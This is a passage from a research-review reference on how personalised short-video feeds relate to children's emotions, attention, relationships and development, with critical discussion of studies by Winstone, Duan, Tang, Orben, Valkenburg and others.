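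In some respects the comparison favours feeds. Television offered far less choice when there were only a few channels. Parents and friends can also be very narrow influences, and a child whose family and friends care only about football may discover chess on YouTube.

These influences would be difficult to measure separately, because they work through each other. Friends send each other clips, parents' viewing affects the recommendations on a shared tablet, and a craze that begins on TikTok can spread in the playground to a child who has no phone. If researchers switched off personalisation for half a class, those children would pick up much of the same craze from the other half. The two groups might end up liking the same things, even if the feed had started the craze.

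## How is use of these feeds related to children's emotions and relationships?

Young people who find it hard to stop watching short videos report considerably more depression, anxiety and self-harm than others, while those who simply watch a lot report only slightly more. Almost all of this evidence is about the use of short videos, and very little is about what recommendation adds.

The research closest to recommendation is a set of interviews with 27 British teenagers about their own feeds. Each sent the researchers two to ten screenshots from TikTok's For You page or Instagram's Explore page, then talked for about an hour about why the app might have recommended those posts and how they felt about them. Two papers came out of the interviews. *Adolescents' Experiences of Social Media Content Types and Wellbeing* (Winstone, Parsonage and colleagues, 2026) covers the kinds of content the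 teenagers saw, and *Algorithmic recommendation and adolescent mental health* (Winstone, Parsonage and colleagues, 2026) covers how the feeds seemed to respond to the teenagers.

Interviews can show how a feed might affect someone, but not how often it does. These participants were volunteers, some of them recruited through mental health networks. They were 14 to 19 years old, with an average age of 17, so they were recalling some of their worst experiences from several years earlier.

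### Calming down and escaping

A video can change a child's mood quickly. A parent who hands a tablet to a screaming three-year-old may get silence within seconds, and a teenager can use a phone to calm themselves in the same way. But children learn to manage feelings partly by practising, so a child who always has a video to hand may get less practice at coping with boredom or disappointment. Whatever upset the child may also still be there when the video ends.

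Some of the teenagers found relief in social media, while others felt guilty or empty after a long session. A 17-year-old boy told Winstone and colleagues that it had distracted him during a bereavement and called it "a mini platform to escape reality". A 19-year-old woman opened TikTok whenever she was bored or unhappy, hoping for cute videos. A 15-year-old who liked cars said he could have done much more with the two hours he had just spent scrolling, although he thought the people behind the algorithm were doing their job well.

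Videos don't have to be personalised to comfort children, since a favourite cartoon also calms a toddler. But a feed tailored to the clips that cheer a child up is probably a better distraction than a random one, which would make it more comforting and harder to leave.

Unhappy children may turn to videos for comfort, which complicates every survey in this section. Heavy viewers would then be unhappier than other children on average, even if the videos made them feel better.

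### Comparison with others

Teenagers have always compared themselves with the people around them. On a feed, they also compare themselves with strangers who are unusually good-looking or rich and who post their best pictures.

Knowing that someone's appearance has been enhanced doesn't seem to protect teenagers much. A 17-year-old girl told Winstone and colleagues that she still compared herself with women in videos, even when she knew they were wearing make-up, using a filter or had had surgery. Appearance is also hard to avoid, because attractive people appear in videos about travel, food and fitness too. One young woman said that she didn't think she was paying attention to how people looked in holiday videos, but that the images still built up into an idea of how she should look on holiday. Videos about wealth had a similar effect on a few participants. One boy remembered watching them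 during the pandemic and wondering why he didn't have any money.

How much teenagers compare themselves with others may depend more on which service they use than on whether it recommends content. *Negative feelings about life are more common among teens on Instagram* (Dolan, 2026) describes a survey in which American teenagers who used TikTok and Instagram were much more likely to report negative comparison and lost sleep than those who used YouTube. All three services recommend videos based on past behaviour, so recommendation alone can't explain the difference. A teenager may compare herself less with someone building a castle in Minecraft than with someone showing off an outfit.

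A recommendation system could still make comparison worse by showing more of these images to the teenagers who linger on them. The participants believed this happens, because such images reliably get attention. To test it, researchers would need to compare how the same teenagers feel after a personalised feed and after an unpersonalised one showing similar people.

### When one pause brings more of the same

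The link between feeds and mood that depends most on recommendation is a feedback loop. When a teenager who feels low lingers on a sad video, the system counts the extra seconds as interest and recommends more sad videos. Those videos may then lower the teenager's mood, making the teenager more likely to linger on the next one.

Several participants described something like this to Winstone and colleagues. A 19-year-old said she would open Instagram for a break, pause on a couple of videos that matched her mood, and find that "it just spirals". Some spirals began with disapproval or concern for others. An 18-year-old trans boy used to leave critical comments under homophobic videos and was then shown more of them. "TikTok doesn't know that I'm commenting because I dislike it," he said.

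The most worrying accounts concerned self-harm and eating disorders. A 17-year-old girl said that when she was younger she had liked such posts and followed their creators because she thought she wanted to be like them. Another participant had found self-harm content comforting at 13 but later decided it had been harmful, and it kept appearing years afterwards. An 18-year-old described interacting with a gentle trend about old scars. When the posts began to show recent injuries, she pressed "Not interested".

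The simple rule used earlier for animal and building clips helps explain why a feed might stay sad after a teenager has recovered. Suppose a teenage girl's feed is 5% sad clips. One bad evening, she watches 80% of the sad clips and 40% of the others. Each round doubles the ratio of sad clips to other clips, so after five rounds sad clips make up 63% of her feed. The next day she feels better and watches 40% of both kinds. The feed stays at 63%, because equal watch rates leave the ratio unchanged. To get back to 5%, she would have to watch sad clips only half as often as the others for another five rounds. Real feeds add variety and new subjects, so this example exaggerates the change, but it shows that losing interest in a subject may not be enough to remove it from a feed.

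The same loop can also be pleasant, and participants described comforting videos that led to more comforting videos. *Algorithms of Emotional Turbulence*, Pomplun's doctoral study of younger adolescents, quotes a 13-year-old girl who described watching a very funny video and then, a few swipes later, "the saddest, meanest video you've ever seen". She was complaining about sudden changes of mood rather than a slow drift, and a random feed would also cause such changes.

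Many of the teenagers in the British interviews understood well how their feeds worked but felt they had little influence over them. They found blocking, reporting and "Not interested" slow and unreliable. They may underrate "Not interested", which worked much better than skipping in the audit by Kaplan and colleagues, at least for cooking videos. But the simulated users in that audit pressed it after every cooking video, which would be hard for someone who is upset. Even a few remaining videos also matter more when they are about self-harm than when they are about cooking.

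Winstone and colleagues conclude that young people's wellbeing online depends mainly on repeated exposure of this kind rather than on single posts. That is too strong a conclusion to draw from 27 interviews. The participants could see what the app recommended but could only guess why, and people who feel low tend to notice and remember sad things, so a feed might seem to have become sadder when it hadn't. Researchers could check by recording what teenagers see and asking about their mood several times a day. If low moods and sad feeds do reinforce each other, a low mood should predict a sadder feed the next day, and a sadder feed should predict a lower mood after that.

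### Less time with family and friends

Children learn to get on with people mostly by spending time with them. An evening on a feed can replace some of that practice, such as an argument with a brother, a long chat with a friend or a dull family meal.

Wang, Stevenson and Wang (2026), in *Regulating short-form video addiction*, argue that minors with less time for face-to-face contact are more likely to avoid social situations, talk less with their families and feel distant from other young people. This is plausible, but their article is a proposal for changing Chinese law rather than a study of children. The link could easily run the other way, since children who are shy or whose parents fight may stay in their rooms with a phone.

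Personalised selection might also affect family relationships, because it gives each person a different set of videos. Two sisters watching one television have to agree on a programme and can laugh at the same joke. With a phone each, they may have little to say to each other about what they are watching. But friends frequently send each other clips, and a video chosen for one child is often funny to another.

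Giving up a feed can also harm friendships. Some teenagers who had taken a break from an app told Winstone and colleagues that they had missed conversations and jokes that everyone else understood. Families in the British government's pilots also reported that teenagers lost contact with friends when they removed their apps. So children who spend less time on social media won't necessarily spend more time with other people, especially if their friends all still use it.

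### Suicidal thoughts and self-injury

In a study published in JAMA Pediatrics on 23 November 2026, Duan and colleagues surveyed 10,048 young people aged 10 to 18 in southern China once a year from 2022 to 2024. They asked participants how long they watched short videos, how hard they found it to control their viewing, and whether they had had suicidal thoughts or hurt themselves.

According to Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study of short form video use*, the researchers defined excessive use as more than three hours a day and used eight questions to identify what they called addictive use. Their term is close to what this reference calls problematic use. Children of the Digital Age's *Short-Form Videos and Children's Mental Health* (2026) reports that at the first survey, 11.2% of participants had only excessive use, 14.6% had only addictive use, and 10.2% had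 both. More than half of those with addictive use therefore watched for three hours a day or less.

The main results, shown in the table, are how much higher the estimated risk of each problem was for every additional yearly survey in which a participant reported both patterns.

| Problem | Increase in risk per additional survey |
|---|---|
| Behavioural difficulties | 66% |
| Suicide attempt | 63% |
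| Emotional difficulties | 47% |
| Self-injury without suicidal intent | 33% |
| Suicidal thoughts | 26% |

These are relative increases. About 40 in every 1,000 participants reported a suicide attempt, and a 63% increase would raise that to about 65. If the increases multiply from one survey to the next, someone who reported both patterns all three times would have about 4.3 times the risk of someone who never did (1.63 × 1.63 × 1.63). Such a strong link makes this pattern of viewing a good reason to ask a teenager how they are.

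The evidence that the videos caused the depression is much weaker. Nick Ballou, a researcher at Imperial College London, told the Science Media Centre that questionnaires for addictive use often ask whether people watch short videos to relieve feelings such as guilt, anxiety or depression. The questionnaires therefore partly measure depression, as they do inattention. Ballou also said that depressed people tend to overestimate how much they watch. The psychiatrist Joaquim Raduà added that bullying or trouble at home could both make a teenager miserable and lead them to turn to their phone.

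Duan and colleagues also looked at young people who had both patterns at first but later reported low levels of both. Compared with those whose levels had been low throughout, this group no longer had a significantly higher risk of suicidal thoughts, suicide attempts or self-injury. Cutting down may have helped, but teenagers whose lives improve for other reasons may also lose interest in scrolling, and the group may have been too small to show a difference in something as rare as a suicide attempt. Their risk of emotional difficulties was still 63% higher, and of behavioural difficulties 120% higher. This could mean that the viewing had done lasting harm, or that these young people had more difficulties to begin with.

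The published accounts of the study describe no measure of what the feeds recommended, so it is about people who used personalised feeds rather than personalisation itself. A teenager who watched three hours of football would count the same as one who watched three hours of videos about despair.

### Watching a lot and struggling to stop

Other research also finds that loss of control is more closely related to mental health than time spent watching is. *Association Between Short-Form Video Use and Mental Health*, by Tang, Zhang and colleagues, reviewed 58 studies with 96,676 participants and pooled the results of most of the studies. It separated problematic use from routine use, meaning how long or how often people watched.

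| | Correlation with problematic use | Correlation with routine use |
|---|---|---|
| Depression | 0.34 | 0.09 |
| Anxiety | 0.38 | −0.02 (could be chance) |
| Stress | 0.44 | 0.23 (one study) |
| Negative feelings | 0.30 | No significant link |
| Loneliness | 0.33 | Too few studies |
| Boredom | 0.42 | Too few studies |

Based on the squared correlations, problematic use is associated with about 12% of the variation in depression, and routine use with less than 1%. The link with routine use is also uncertain, because it stopped being statistically significant when the researchers left out any one of several studies. Reviews by Nguyen and colleagues and by Ebster and colleagues also found links between short-video use and poorer mental health.

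The 58 studies that Tang and colleagues reviewed have the usual weaknesses. Fifty-five came from China, 52 surveyed people only once, and the average age ranged from about 12 in one study to about 71 in another. The correlation between routine viewing and anxiety was −0.02, with a margin of error from −0.18 to 0.14, so there is no real sign of a benefit or a harm. This is inconsistent with the review's discussion section, which describes a significant link between routine viewing and lower anxiety and suggests that watching may relieve anxiety in some people.

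Tang and colleagues note that the correlations for problematic short-video use are higher than those earlier reviews found for problematic use of phones, the internet or social media. They suggest that personalised recommendation and the speed of the videos may be part of the reason. This is a guess, because they left out experiments that assigned people particular videos to watch, and surveys about short-video apps can't separate the effects of recommendation from those of the apps' other features.

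The pattern found in China also appears in the United States. Columbia University's *Addictive Use of Social Media, Not Total Time* describes a study, published in JAMA in June 2025, that followed nearly 4,300 American children for four years. Social media use that interfered with schoolwork, chores or other activities was associated with worse mental health, but total screen time was not. According to Children of the Digital Age, children with high levels of addictive social media use had more than twice the risk of suicidal behaviour.

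Losing control of their viewing may harm children, perhaps because they lose sleep and quarrel with their parents. Or it may be mostly a sign that something else is wrong. We can't tell which from the questionnaires.

Spending very long hours on social media may still matter. Neuroscience News reports on a study that surveyed 1,066 young people every year from 2018 to 2025, starting at an average age of 12. Teenagers who used social media for six or more hours a day were twice as likely to have anxiety symptoms as those who used it for less than an hour, and three times as likely to report suicidal thoughts. Neuroscience News also mentions that distressed teenagers may go to social media to escape.

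### Which comes first?

Studies that follow the same children over time often find that the link runs in both directions. Wang and colleagues describe a study of 1,143 Chinese high-school students in which anxiety predicted later short-video addiction, and addiction predicted later anxiety. Difficulty waiting for a reward was part of the link. For example, an anxious girl might scroll instead of revising because the relief is immediate and the exam is weeks away. Falling behind on revision might then make her more anxious.

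Screen use in general seems both to lead to emotional and social problems in children and to result from them. *Electronic Screen Use and Children's Socioemotional Problems* (Pires Vasconcellos, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) combined 132 longitudinal studies and found small effects of about the same size (0.06) in both directions. A tablet may therefore be making an unhappy child feel worse, but the unhappiness may also be why the child picked it up.

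The largest of these syntheses, *Digital Media Use and Child Health and Development* (Teague, Somoray and colleagues, 2026), reviewed 153 longitudinal studies of people under 19 and looked at different kinds of media separately. Social media use had small correlations with later depression (0.09), behaviour problems (0.13), self-injurious thoughts and behaviour (0.11), and a poorer view of oneself (−0.14). Video game use had little correlation with depression but was associated with more aggression (0.16) and with helping others less.

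Teague and colleagues say that their results show the order of events, but only about a fifth of the results they pooled adjusted for how the children were doing at the start. Suppose a girl is depressed at 12, uses social media a lot, and is still depressed at 13. Unless researchers adjust for her depression at 12, her social media use will seem to predict her depression at 13, even if it made no difference.

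Two details in the review suggest that the average figure for depression may be misleading. The link was stronger over follow-ups of up to a year (0.12) than over one to three years (0.04) or longer (0.03). A short-lived harm would produce this pattern, but so would moods and habits that rise and fall together. The link was also 0.10 weaker when a clinician or researcher assessed the depression than when the child did. That gap is about as large as the average link itself, although few studies used an outside assessor. It may arise because children who feel bad about themselves answer more negatively about both their mood and their phone use.

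A Scottish cohort study published in 2026 found only limited and inconsistent links among children aged 5 to 15.

None of this broader research studies recommendation separately. The studies in Teague and colleagues' review go back as far as 2000 and cover social media from early networking sites to TikTok. Pires Vasconcellos and colleagues looked at screens in general. These reviews are mainly useful for checking the bigger numbers from one-time surveys of short-video users.

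### A main cause of worse mental health, or a small one?

Researchers have argued for years about whether phones and social media are a main cause of worsening mental health among teenagers. The best-known case that they are is *The Anxious Generation* (2024) by Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University. He argues that smartphones replaced free play and time with friends between about 2010 and 2015, and that teenagers in many countries became more anxious and depressed as a result. Several years before the book, Jean Twenge, a psychologist at San Diego State University, drew attention to the same turning point in American surveys.

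The strongest evidence from Jonathan Haidt and others who argue that smartphones harm teenagers' mental health is the timing. Depression and self-harm rose among teenagers, especially girls, in several English-speaking countries at about the time most teenagers got smartphones. In a 2024 review of Haidt's book, Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, replied that two things can rise together without one causing the other, and pointed to other possible causes such as economic hardship, violence and the opioid epidemic. Haidt answers that problems specific to the United States can't explain a rise in Britain or Australia. Odgers and others respond that the rise didn't occur everywhere smartphones spread, and that doctors also got better at looking for depression and recording it.

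The other side argues mostly that the links are small. In 2019 Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski, a psychologist at Oxford, analysed surveys of more than 350,000 British and American teenagers in thousands of defensible ways, to avoid picking the one that gave the most striking answer. Digital technology use accounted for at most 0.4% of the variation in wellbeing, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06.

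Twenge, Haidt and colleagues objected that this average mixed television with social media and boys with girls, and that heavy and light users can differ greatly even when use explains a tiny share of the variation. The second point is partly right. Suppose that 10% of teenagers are depressed, that depression scores follow a bell curve, and that their correlation with social media use is 0.09, as in Teague and colleagues' review. Then about 13% of teenagers whose use is two standard deviations above average would be depressed, compared with about 8% of those one standard deviation below average. The heavy users would be about 1.6 times as likely to be depressed as the light users, although social media use accounts for less than 1% of the variation in depression scores.

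But a link of that size is too small to explain the whole rise. In American surveys, the rate of teenage depression nearly doubled during the 2010s. If the average teenager's social media use rose by two standard deviations, and the whole correlation were causal, a depression rate of 10% would rise to about 13.5%, roughly a third of the increase needed to double it. The true share would be smaller if some of the correlation comes from unhappy teenagers using social media more, which Odgers thinks is more likely than the reverse. It would be larger if poor measurement of use has hidden part of the effect.

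Haidt reasonably objects that this calculation, by comparing heavy and light users, misses any harm that falls on both. If all her classmates go home to their phones, a girl without one has nobody to meet in the park and may be as lonely as they are. A study of individuals would then find no difference in loneliness between her and them. Haidt's explanation could be true but is hard to test, and it also means that studies of individuals can't be strong evidence for his view. The Bradford trial, which limits social media for whole year groups, should detect some of this effect if it exists.

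On present evidence, social media probably contributes a little to the average teenager's unhappiness, and more for some teenagers than for others. The claim that it is the main cause depends on effects on whole groups that nobody has measured well. Orben and Przybylski's result doesn't rule out those effects, and we can infer little from it about how seeing self-harm videos every night affects a teenager.

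The debate has recently shifted from how long children spend on screens to how digital products are designed. Almeida (2026), in *Beyond screen time*, reports that an international group of researchers regards digital media as a public health problem. They argue that willpower alone won't protect children from designs that serve commercial interests, and they compare the companies' resistance to regulation with the tobacco industry's. This focus on design makes recommendation more central to the debate, but evidence about recommendation itself is still missing.

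The timing makes personalised short-video feeds an unlikely original cause of the rise that Haidt describes. Instagram showed posts in chronological order until 2016, and TikTok reached users outside China only in 2017, after much of the rise had happened. Facebook and YouTube were already choosing what to show people, so recommendation may have played some part, and newer feeds could have made things worse since. But most of Haidt's argument is about lost sleep and lost time with friends, and it would apply just as well to phones used for group chats.

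The closest to a direct test is the two-week trial in which people in the European Union turned off TikTok's personalisation, which found no measurable change in their mental health. Because the trial was so short and participants' ages were not published, it is weak evidence about 13-year-olds. Georgia Tech's *New Study Could Show How TikTok's Algorithm Affects Youth Mental Health* (2026) describes a longer study, now under way, that will use data from more than 10,000 adolescents over several years to investigate both the recommendation algorithm and passive viewing.

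## Which children are most affected, and do some benefit?

Researchers can't yet say reliably which children personalised feeds affect most. Short-form video seems to be more strongly linked to inattention in younger children, and social media use predicts lower life satisfaction at some ages but not at others. Teenagers of the same age also seem to react differently to social media, and some feel better after using it. Children can learn from well-made video, but the best evidence comes from television, which shows every child the same programme.

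A group of children can be more affected because they watch more, or because each hour affects them more. Surveys often show which children watch more, but this doesn't establish that an hour of watching harms them more than it harms other children.

### Toddlers

McHarg, Ribner and colleagues (2020), in *Screen Time and Executive Function in Toddlerhood*, followed 193 British children from age 2 to age 3 and analysed data from 179 of them. At both ages, the children did short tests of executive function. In one, they looked for toy cars hidden in five garages. In another, they had to point to a large spoon when the researcher said "baby" and a small one when the researcher said "mummy".

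The two-year-olds averaged about 85 minutes of screen time a day. Each extra hour or so a day at age 2 was associated with a score 0.20 standard deviations lower at age 3, after adjusting for earlier scores, vocabulary, parents' education and screen time at age 3.

That last adjustment matters a great deal. The simple correlation between screen time at 2 and executive function at 3 was only −0.12, which could be chance. Screen time at 3 had a correlation of 0.06 with executive function at 3, and of 0.56 with screen time at 2. In a model with just the two measures of screen time, the coefficient for age 2 would be:

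(−0.12 − 0.06 × 0.56) ÷ (1 − 0.56²) = −0.22

Adjusting for screen time at age 3 nearly doubles the apparent harm from screen time at age 2. In the full model, screen time at age 3 has a coefficient of +0.18, although that could be due to chance. It is hard to see why screens would weaken executive function at age 2 and strengthen it almost as much at age 3, so this result is weak evidence of harm.

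The evidence is also mostly about television. In interviews, parents said that even on phones and tablets their children mainly watched television programmes.

The wider research on young children has the same limitation. *Associations Between Early Screen Exposure and Neurocognitive Outcomes in Children* (Panayotova and Yakabova, 2026) reviewed 43 studies of children aged 2 to 5. Of these, 31 included television viewing, 18 included phones or tablets, and 12 included background television. The review does not list recommended video as a separate category.

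The most consistent findings were that children with more screen time had weaker language skills, especially in speaking, and poorer attention. Results for working memory and impulse control were mixed. Many links shrank when researchers adjusted for parents' education and how much families read at home. Toddlers may depend on recommendations more than older children because they can't type a search, but these studies can't show whether that matters. The autoplay experiment with children aged three to five comes closer to answering this, but it tested how viewing ended rather than how an app chose the videos.

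### From preschool to primary school

Two surveys from Thailand were specifically about short-form video. *Association between short-form video media use...* (Aroonkamonsri, 2026) covered preschool children, and *Short‐Form Video Media Use Is Associated With Greater Inattentive Symptoms* (Chiencharoenthanakij, Yothamart and colleagues, 2025) covered school-age children. In both, parents or other carers estimated viewing time and rated behaviour on the same questionnaire.

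| | Ages 3 to 5 | Ages 6 to 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of children | 214 | 528 |
| Average short-form video per day | 1.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| Inattention | × 1.33 | × 1.04 |
| Hyperactivity and impulsiveness | × 1.20 | × 1.00 (no link) |
| Defiant behaviour | × 1.14 | × 1.02 (could be chance) |
| Adjustment for screen use | Other kinds of screen use | Total screen time |

Among school-age children, each extra hour of short video a day was associated with a 4% higher inattention score (a factor of 1.04). The average score was 9.0, so the difference was about 0.36 points, or 0.06 standard deviations. If the preschool factor of 1.33 is also per hour, two extra hours a day would be associated with a 77% higher score in preschool children (1.33 × 1.33) and an 8% higher score in school-age children.

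The two factors measure slightly different things. When total screen time is held constant, an extra hour of short video replaces an hour of other screen use. When other screen use is held constant, the extra hour adds to the total, which would probably produce a stronger link. But the school-age factor was only 1.08 before any adjustment, so this difference in method probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

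In the school-age survey, the link with inattention also weakened by about one percentage point for each year of age. Chiencharoenthanakij and colleagues think that younger brains may be more vulnerable. However, they looked for differences by several characteristics, so this one could be due to chance.

Age may also change who decides what a child watches. A parent may hand a restless four-year-old a phone to get through dinner, while a twelve-year-old picks one up without asking. So the link could be stronger in younger children because their behaviour affects how much their parents let them watch.

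Both surveys recruited families from vaccination clinics and child psychiatry clinics. In the school-age sample, 13.8% of the children came from the psychiatric clinic and 11.6% had an ADHD diagnosis. Recruiting from psychiatric clinics gives researchers enough children with severe symptoms to study, but it may exaggerate the link. Parents are more likely to take a child to a psychiatrist if the child is inattentive and constantly on a phone than if the child watches just as much but does well at school.

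*Short-form video consumption in primary school children*, a study of 376 pupils in Bern, Switzerland, gives another reason for caution. Parents reported that their children watched an average of only eight minutes of short video a day, about a fourteenth of the Thai school-age figure. Children who watched more still had more inattentive behaviour and weaker reading, but they did no worse at maths or in tests of cognitive control, which covers skills such as resisting distraction. Eight minutes a day seems too little to do much damage to reading, so short-video use probably reflects, in part, other differences between families. For example, children whose parents had less education watched more.

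### Ages of sensitivity in adolescence

The best-known study of age differences among teenagers is Orben, Przybylski and colleagues (2022), *Windows of developmental sensitivity to social media*. It used yearly surveys of 17,409 British people aged 10 to 21 to test whether, at each age, those who used social media more than they usually did were less satisfied with life a year later.

| | Ages when higher use predicted lower life satisfaction | Size (standardised) |
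|---|---|---|
| Girls | 11, 12 and 13 | −0.07 to −0.12 |
| Boys | 14 and 15 | −0.10 to −0.12 |
| Both | 19 | −0.13 |

These effects are small. A 12-year-old girl whose use rose by one step on a five-step scale, such as from "less than an hour" to "1–3 hours", would on average score 0.14 points lower on a seven-point life satisfaction scale the next year.

The researchers ran 22 of these tests, one for each sex at every age from 10 to 20. Seven were significant, compared with about one expected by chance at the usual threshold. The finding that age matters therefore looks fairly reliable, though the exact ages are less certain.

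Orben and colleagues suggest that puberty could explain the earlier ages, since girls usually reach it first, and that leaving home could explain the effect at 19. They had no puberty data to test the first explanation. Starting secondary school is a less likely explanation for the earlier ages, because British boys and girls both start at about 11.

These ages are not a good guide to when a child is ready for TikTok. The data, collected from 2011 to 2018, measure how long people said they spent "chatting or interacting with friends" through social websites. Earlier versions of the survey listed Bebo, Facebook and MySpace as examples. A twelve-year-old could have spent three hours a day messaging classmates without ever seeing a recommended video.

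The sensitive ages may also differ between outcomes. In the American data that Nagata and colleagues analysed, problematic social media use predicted more ADHD symptoms only from age 14 to 16. A girl past the sensitive ages for life satisfaction could therefore still be at a sensitive age for attention.

### Children who are already struggling

Chiencharoenthanakij and colleagues suggest that inattention and short-video use reinforce each other. Even if they do, each hour of use may not harm distractible children more than others. In the study by Nivins and colleagues, the rise in symptoms seems to have been smaller in children with a higher genetic risk of ADHD. Chiencharoenthanakij and colleagues adjusted for psychiatric diagnoses, but they report only age as changing the strength of the link.

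For depressed teenagers, what happens on social media may matter more than how long they use it. Janssen, Valkenburg and colleagues (2025), in *A harsher reality for adolescents with depression on social media*, had 479 Dutch teenagers, about 17% of them clinically depressed, keep a diary for 100 days. The depressed teenagers posted as often and scrolled as long as the others, but felt twice as insecure. *Affective reactivity to upward social comparisons rather than social media use* (2026) reports a similar result for younger adolescents. Reacting more strongly to comparisons with people who seemed better off predicted a rise in depressive symptoms, but using social media more did not.

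A daily time limit would treat all teenagers the same, but a girl who feels worse after every beauty video may be unhappier after 20 minutes than her friend is after two hours.

Family circumstances affect how much children watch. In the study by McHarg and colleagues, two-year-olds tended to have less screen time if their parents had more than a bachelor's degree (a correlation of −0.24 for mothers and −0.34 for fathers). But the children who watch most may not be the most affected by each hour. McHarg and colleagues describe an earlier study in which more screen time at 2 predicted weaker self-regulation at 4, most strongly for children of highly educated parents. This may be because an hour of television replaces more reading and conversation in those homes.

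What parents do during viewing may matter too. Panayotova and Yakabova report that watching together was linked to better language outcomes, particularly when the adult explained things and asked questions. Parents with time to do this may also talk more with their children away from the screen, so shared viewing may not explain all of the benefit.

### How an average near zero can hide opposite effects

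Orben, Dienlin and Przybylski described the effects of social media on teenagers' life satisfaction as "small at best" in *Social media's enduring effect on adolescent life satisfaction* (2019). That could mean that social media hardly affects anyone, or that it helps some teenagers and harms others.

Patti Valkenburg, Ine Beyens and their colleagues in the Netherlands estimate the effect of social media separately for each teenager. They ask the same teenagers about their social media use and mood dozens of times, then check whether each one feels better or worse than usual after using it more than usual. In an early one-week study, *The effect of social media on well-being differs from adolescent to adolescent* (Beyens, Pouwels and colleagues, 2020), 46% of teenagers felt better after browsing without posting, 10% felt worse, and 44% felt no different.

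A later three-week study by the same group found that social media had a negative effect on well-being for 28% of teenagers, a positive one for 26%, and little or none for the rest. Suppose there are 100 such teenagers, and that an hour of social media moves happiness by 4 points on a 100-point scale for everyone it affects:

| Group | Number | Change for each | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feel worse | 28 | −4 | −112 |
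| Feel better | 26 | +4 | +104 |
| No different | 46 | 0 | 0 |
| Everyone | 100 | −0.08 on average | −8 |

The average change was less than a tenth of a point, although more than half of the teenagers felt a real difference.

These percentages are rough because an estimate for a single teenager is very imprecise. The researchers count an effect as positive if it is above 0.05 and negative if it is below -0.05. With about 97 answers from one teenager, chance alone typically shifts a correlation by about 0.10 (1 ÷ √97), twice that cut-off. If social media affected nobody and the researchers analysed each teenager separately, about 31% would still appear to benefit and 31% to be harmed. Their statistical model reduces this problem by pulling uncertain estimates towards the group average, but it can't remove it. Even so, teenagers very probably do differ in how social media affects them.

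Pouwels, Beyens and colleagues (2024), in *Changing or stable*, checked whether the same teenagers were affected in the same way six months later. They studied 297 Dutch teenagers for three weeks in late 2019 and three weeks in June 2020, just after the first Covid lockdown. Each teenager's well-being was fairly stable between the two periods (a correlation of 0.73), but the effect of social media on it was not (0.11). About half moved between the "better", "worse" and "no different" groups, and only 3% were in the "worse" group both times.

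Some of that movement is probably measurement error, and the lockdown may have changed what social media meant to people who couldn't see their friends. Still, the result makes it risky to label a child as vulnerable based on a few weeks of data, since a boy who feels worse after using Instagram in that period may have just broken up with someone.

### Different apps on the same day

The newest of these studies, *Diverse platforms, diverse effects* (van der Wal, Beyens and colleagues, 2025), found much more harm. It used the same 479 teenagers as the depression study, aged 14 to 18, who kept diaries in early 2023. Every evening they reported their time on their three main apps, and how happy, satisfied with themselves and close to their friends they had felt that day. For 60% of them, more social media use was associated with worse scores on at least two of these three measures and better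 scores on none.

The difference from earlier studies may come from which apps the researchers included. The table shows the average link between time spent on each app and feelings that day.

| App | Happiness | Satisfaction with self | Closeness to friends |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | −0.09 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| YouTube | −0.08 | −0.09 | −0.11 |
| Instagram | −0.05 | −0.06 | −0.04 |
| Snapchat | 0.03 | 0.01 (could be chance) | 0.09 |
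| WhatsApp | 0.00 | 0.01 (could be chance) | 0.17 |

Pouwels and colleagues had combined Instagram, Snapchat and WhatsApp. The three apps' figures for happiness average −0.01, the same as the average effect in the first part of their study. So a near-zero average can hide differences between apps as well as between people.

TikTok and YouTube, the apps with the worst results, also depend most on recommendation. Van der Wal and colleagues suggest that recommendation systems may be partly responsible, along with idealised images and designs that encourage long use. But the same pattern would appear even if recommendation made no difference. A teenager who spends Saturday with friends will probably message them to arrange it, watch little YouTube, and feel close to them that evening. On a Saturday alone at home, the same teenager may watch YouTube for hours and feel lonely, because nobody was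 free.

The researchers did not adjust for what else happened each day, and they measured use and feelings on the same evening, so they can't tell which came first. The effects are also small. Happiness was roughly 1 point lower out of 100 on days with about an hour and a half more social media use than usual. The 60% figure may also be too high. The average effect on happiness was −0.08, beyond the cut-off of −0.05, so a model that pulls uncertain estimates towards the average will tend to put doubtful cases in the negative group.

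### What children learn from good video

The best-studied example of educational video is *Sesame Street*, the American television programme for preschool children. In 2013 Marie-Louise Mares and Zhongdang Pan pooled 24 studies of it, with more than 10,000 children in 15 countries. Children who watched it did about 0.29 standard deviations better on outcomes such as letters, numbers and attitudes to other people. This effect is larger than most of the harms that long-term studies have linked to social media.

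The economists Melissa Kearney and Phillip Levine found signs that Sesame Street benefited children. When the programme began in 1969, some American families could not watch it because their television signal was too weak. Children in places with good reception were later more likely to be in the right school year for their age, and the gains were greater in disadvantaged areas. Distance from a transmitter has little to do with how much parents value education, so this is better evidence than a survey of who chose to watch.

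Children under three find it harder to learn from a screen than from a person in the room, although some techniques help, such as pointing at an object and naming it while it is on screen. In *YouTube for young children*, Henderson, Bailes and colleagues (2024) looked for these techniques in 426 videos that 47 American children under three had watched. The children's parents had copied the links from the viewing history in 2020.

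Only 19% of the videos were suitable for the child's age, and 6% had a learning goal. About 40% named things as they showed them, but 73% were fast-paced and 27% contained physical violence. The researchers studied only families who used the main YouTube service, so the results don't apply to YouTube Kids.

Good videos were often popular. Videos that named objects had about 19.3 million views, compared with 4.2 million for those that didn't. But fast-paced videos also had more views than slower ones (13.6 million compared with 1.5 million). A system that promotes popular videos could therefore help a toddler find a good nursery-rhyme video and still favour fast-paced videos.

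### Finding interests and other people

A feed can introduce a child to interests that nobody around them shares, and to people elsewhere who share them. This may matter most to young people who feel alone. When Ellen Simpson and Bryan Semaan interviewed LGBTQ+ TikTok users for a 2021 paper, some described the For You page as a place where they found people like themselves. They also described the system getting their identity wrong or showing them hostile material. Interviews like these don't show how many children benefit, or whether those children would have found the same people by searching.

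The Dutch diaries provide stronger evidence that apps can support friendships, since more than three-quarters of WhatsApp users felt closer to their friends on days when they used it more. But people use WhatsApp mainly to message people they already know, so little of this benefit can come from recommendations.

### Does recommendation add to the benefit?

Some services take educational value into account. In 2021, YouTube published quality principles for children's videos, such as encouraging curiosity or a love of learning, and it says it recommends videos more if they meet these principles. TikTok has had a separate feed for science, technology, engineering and maths since 2023, with outside organisations checking the videos, though a child may swipe straight back to the main feed. Neither feature is by itself evidence that children learn more.

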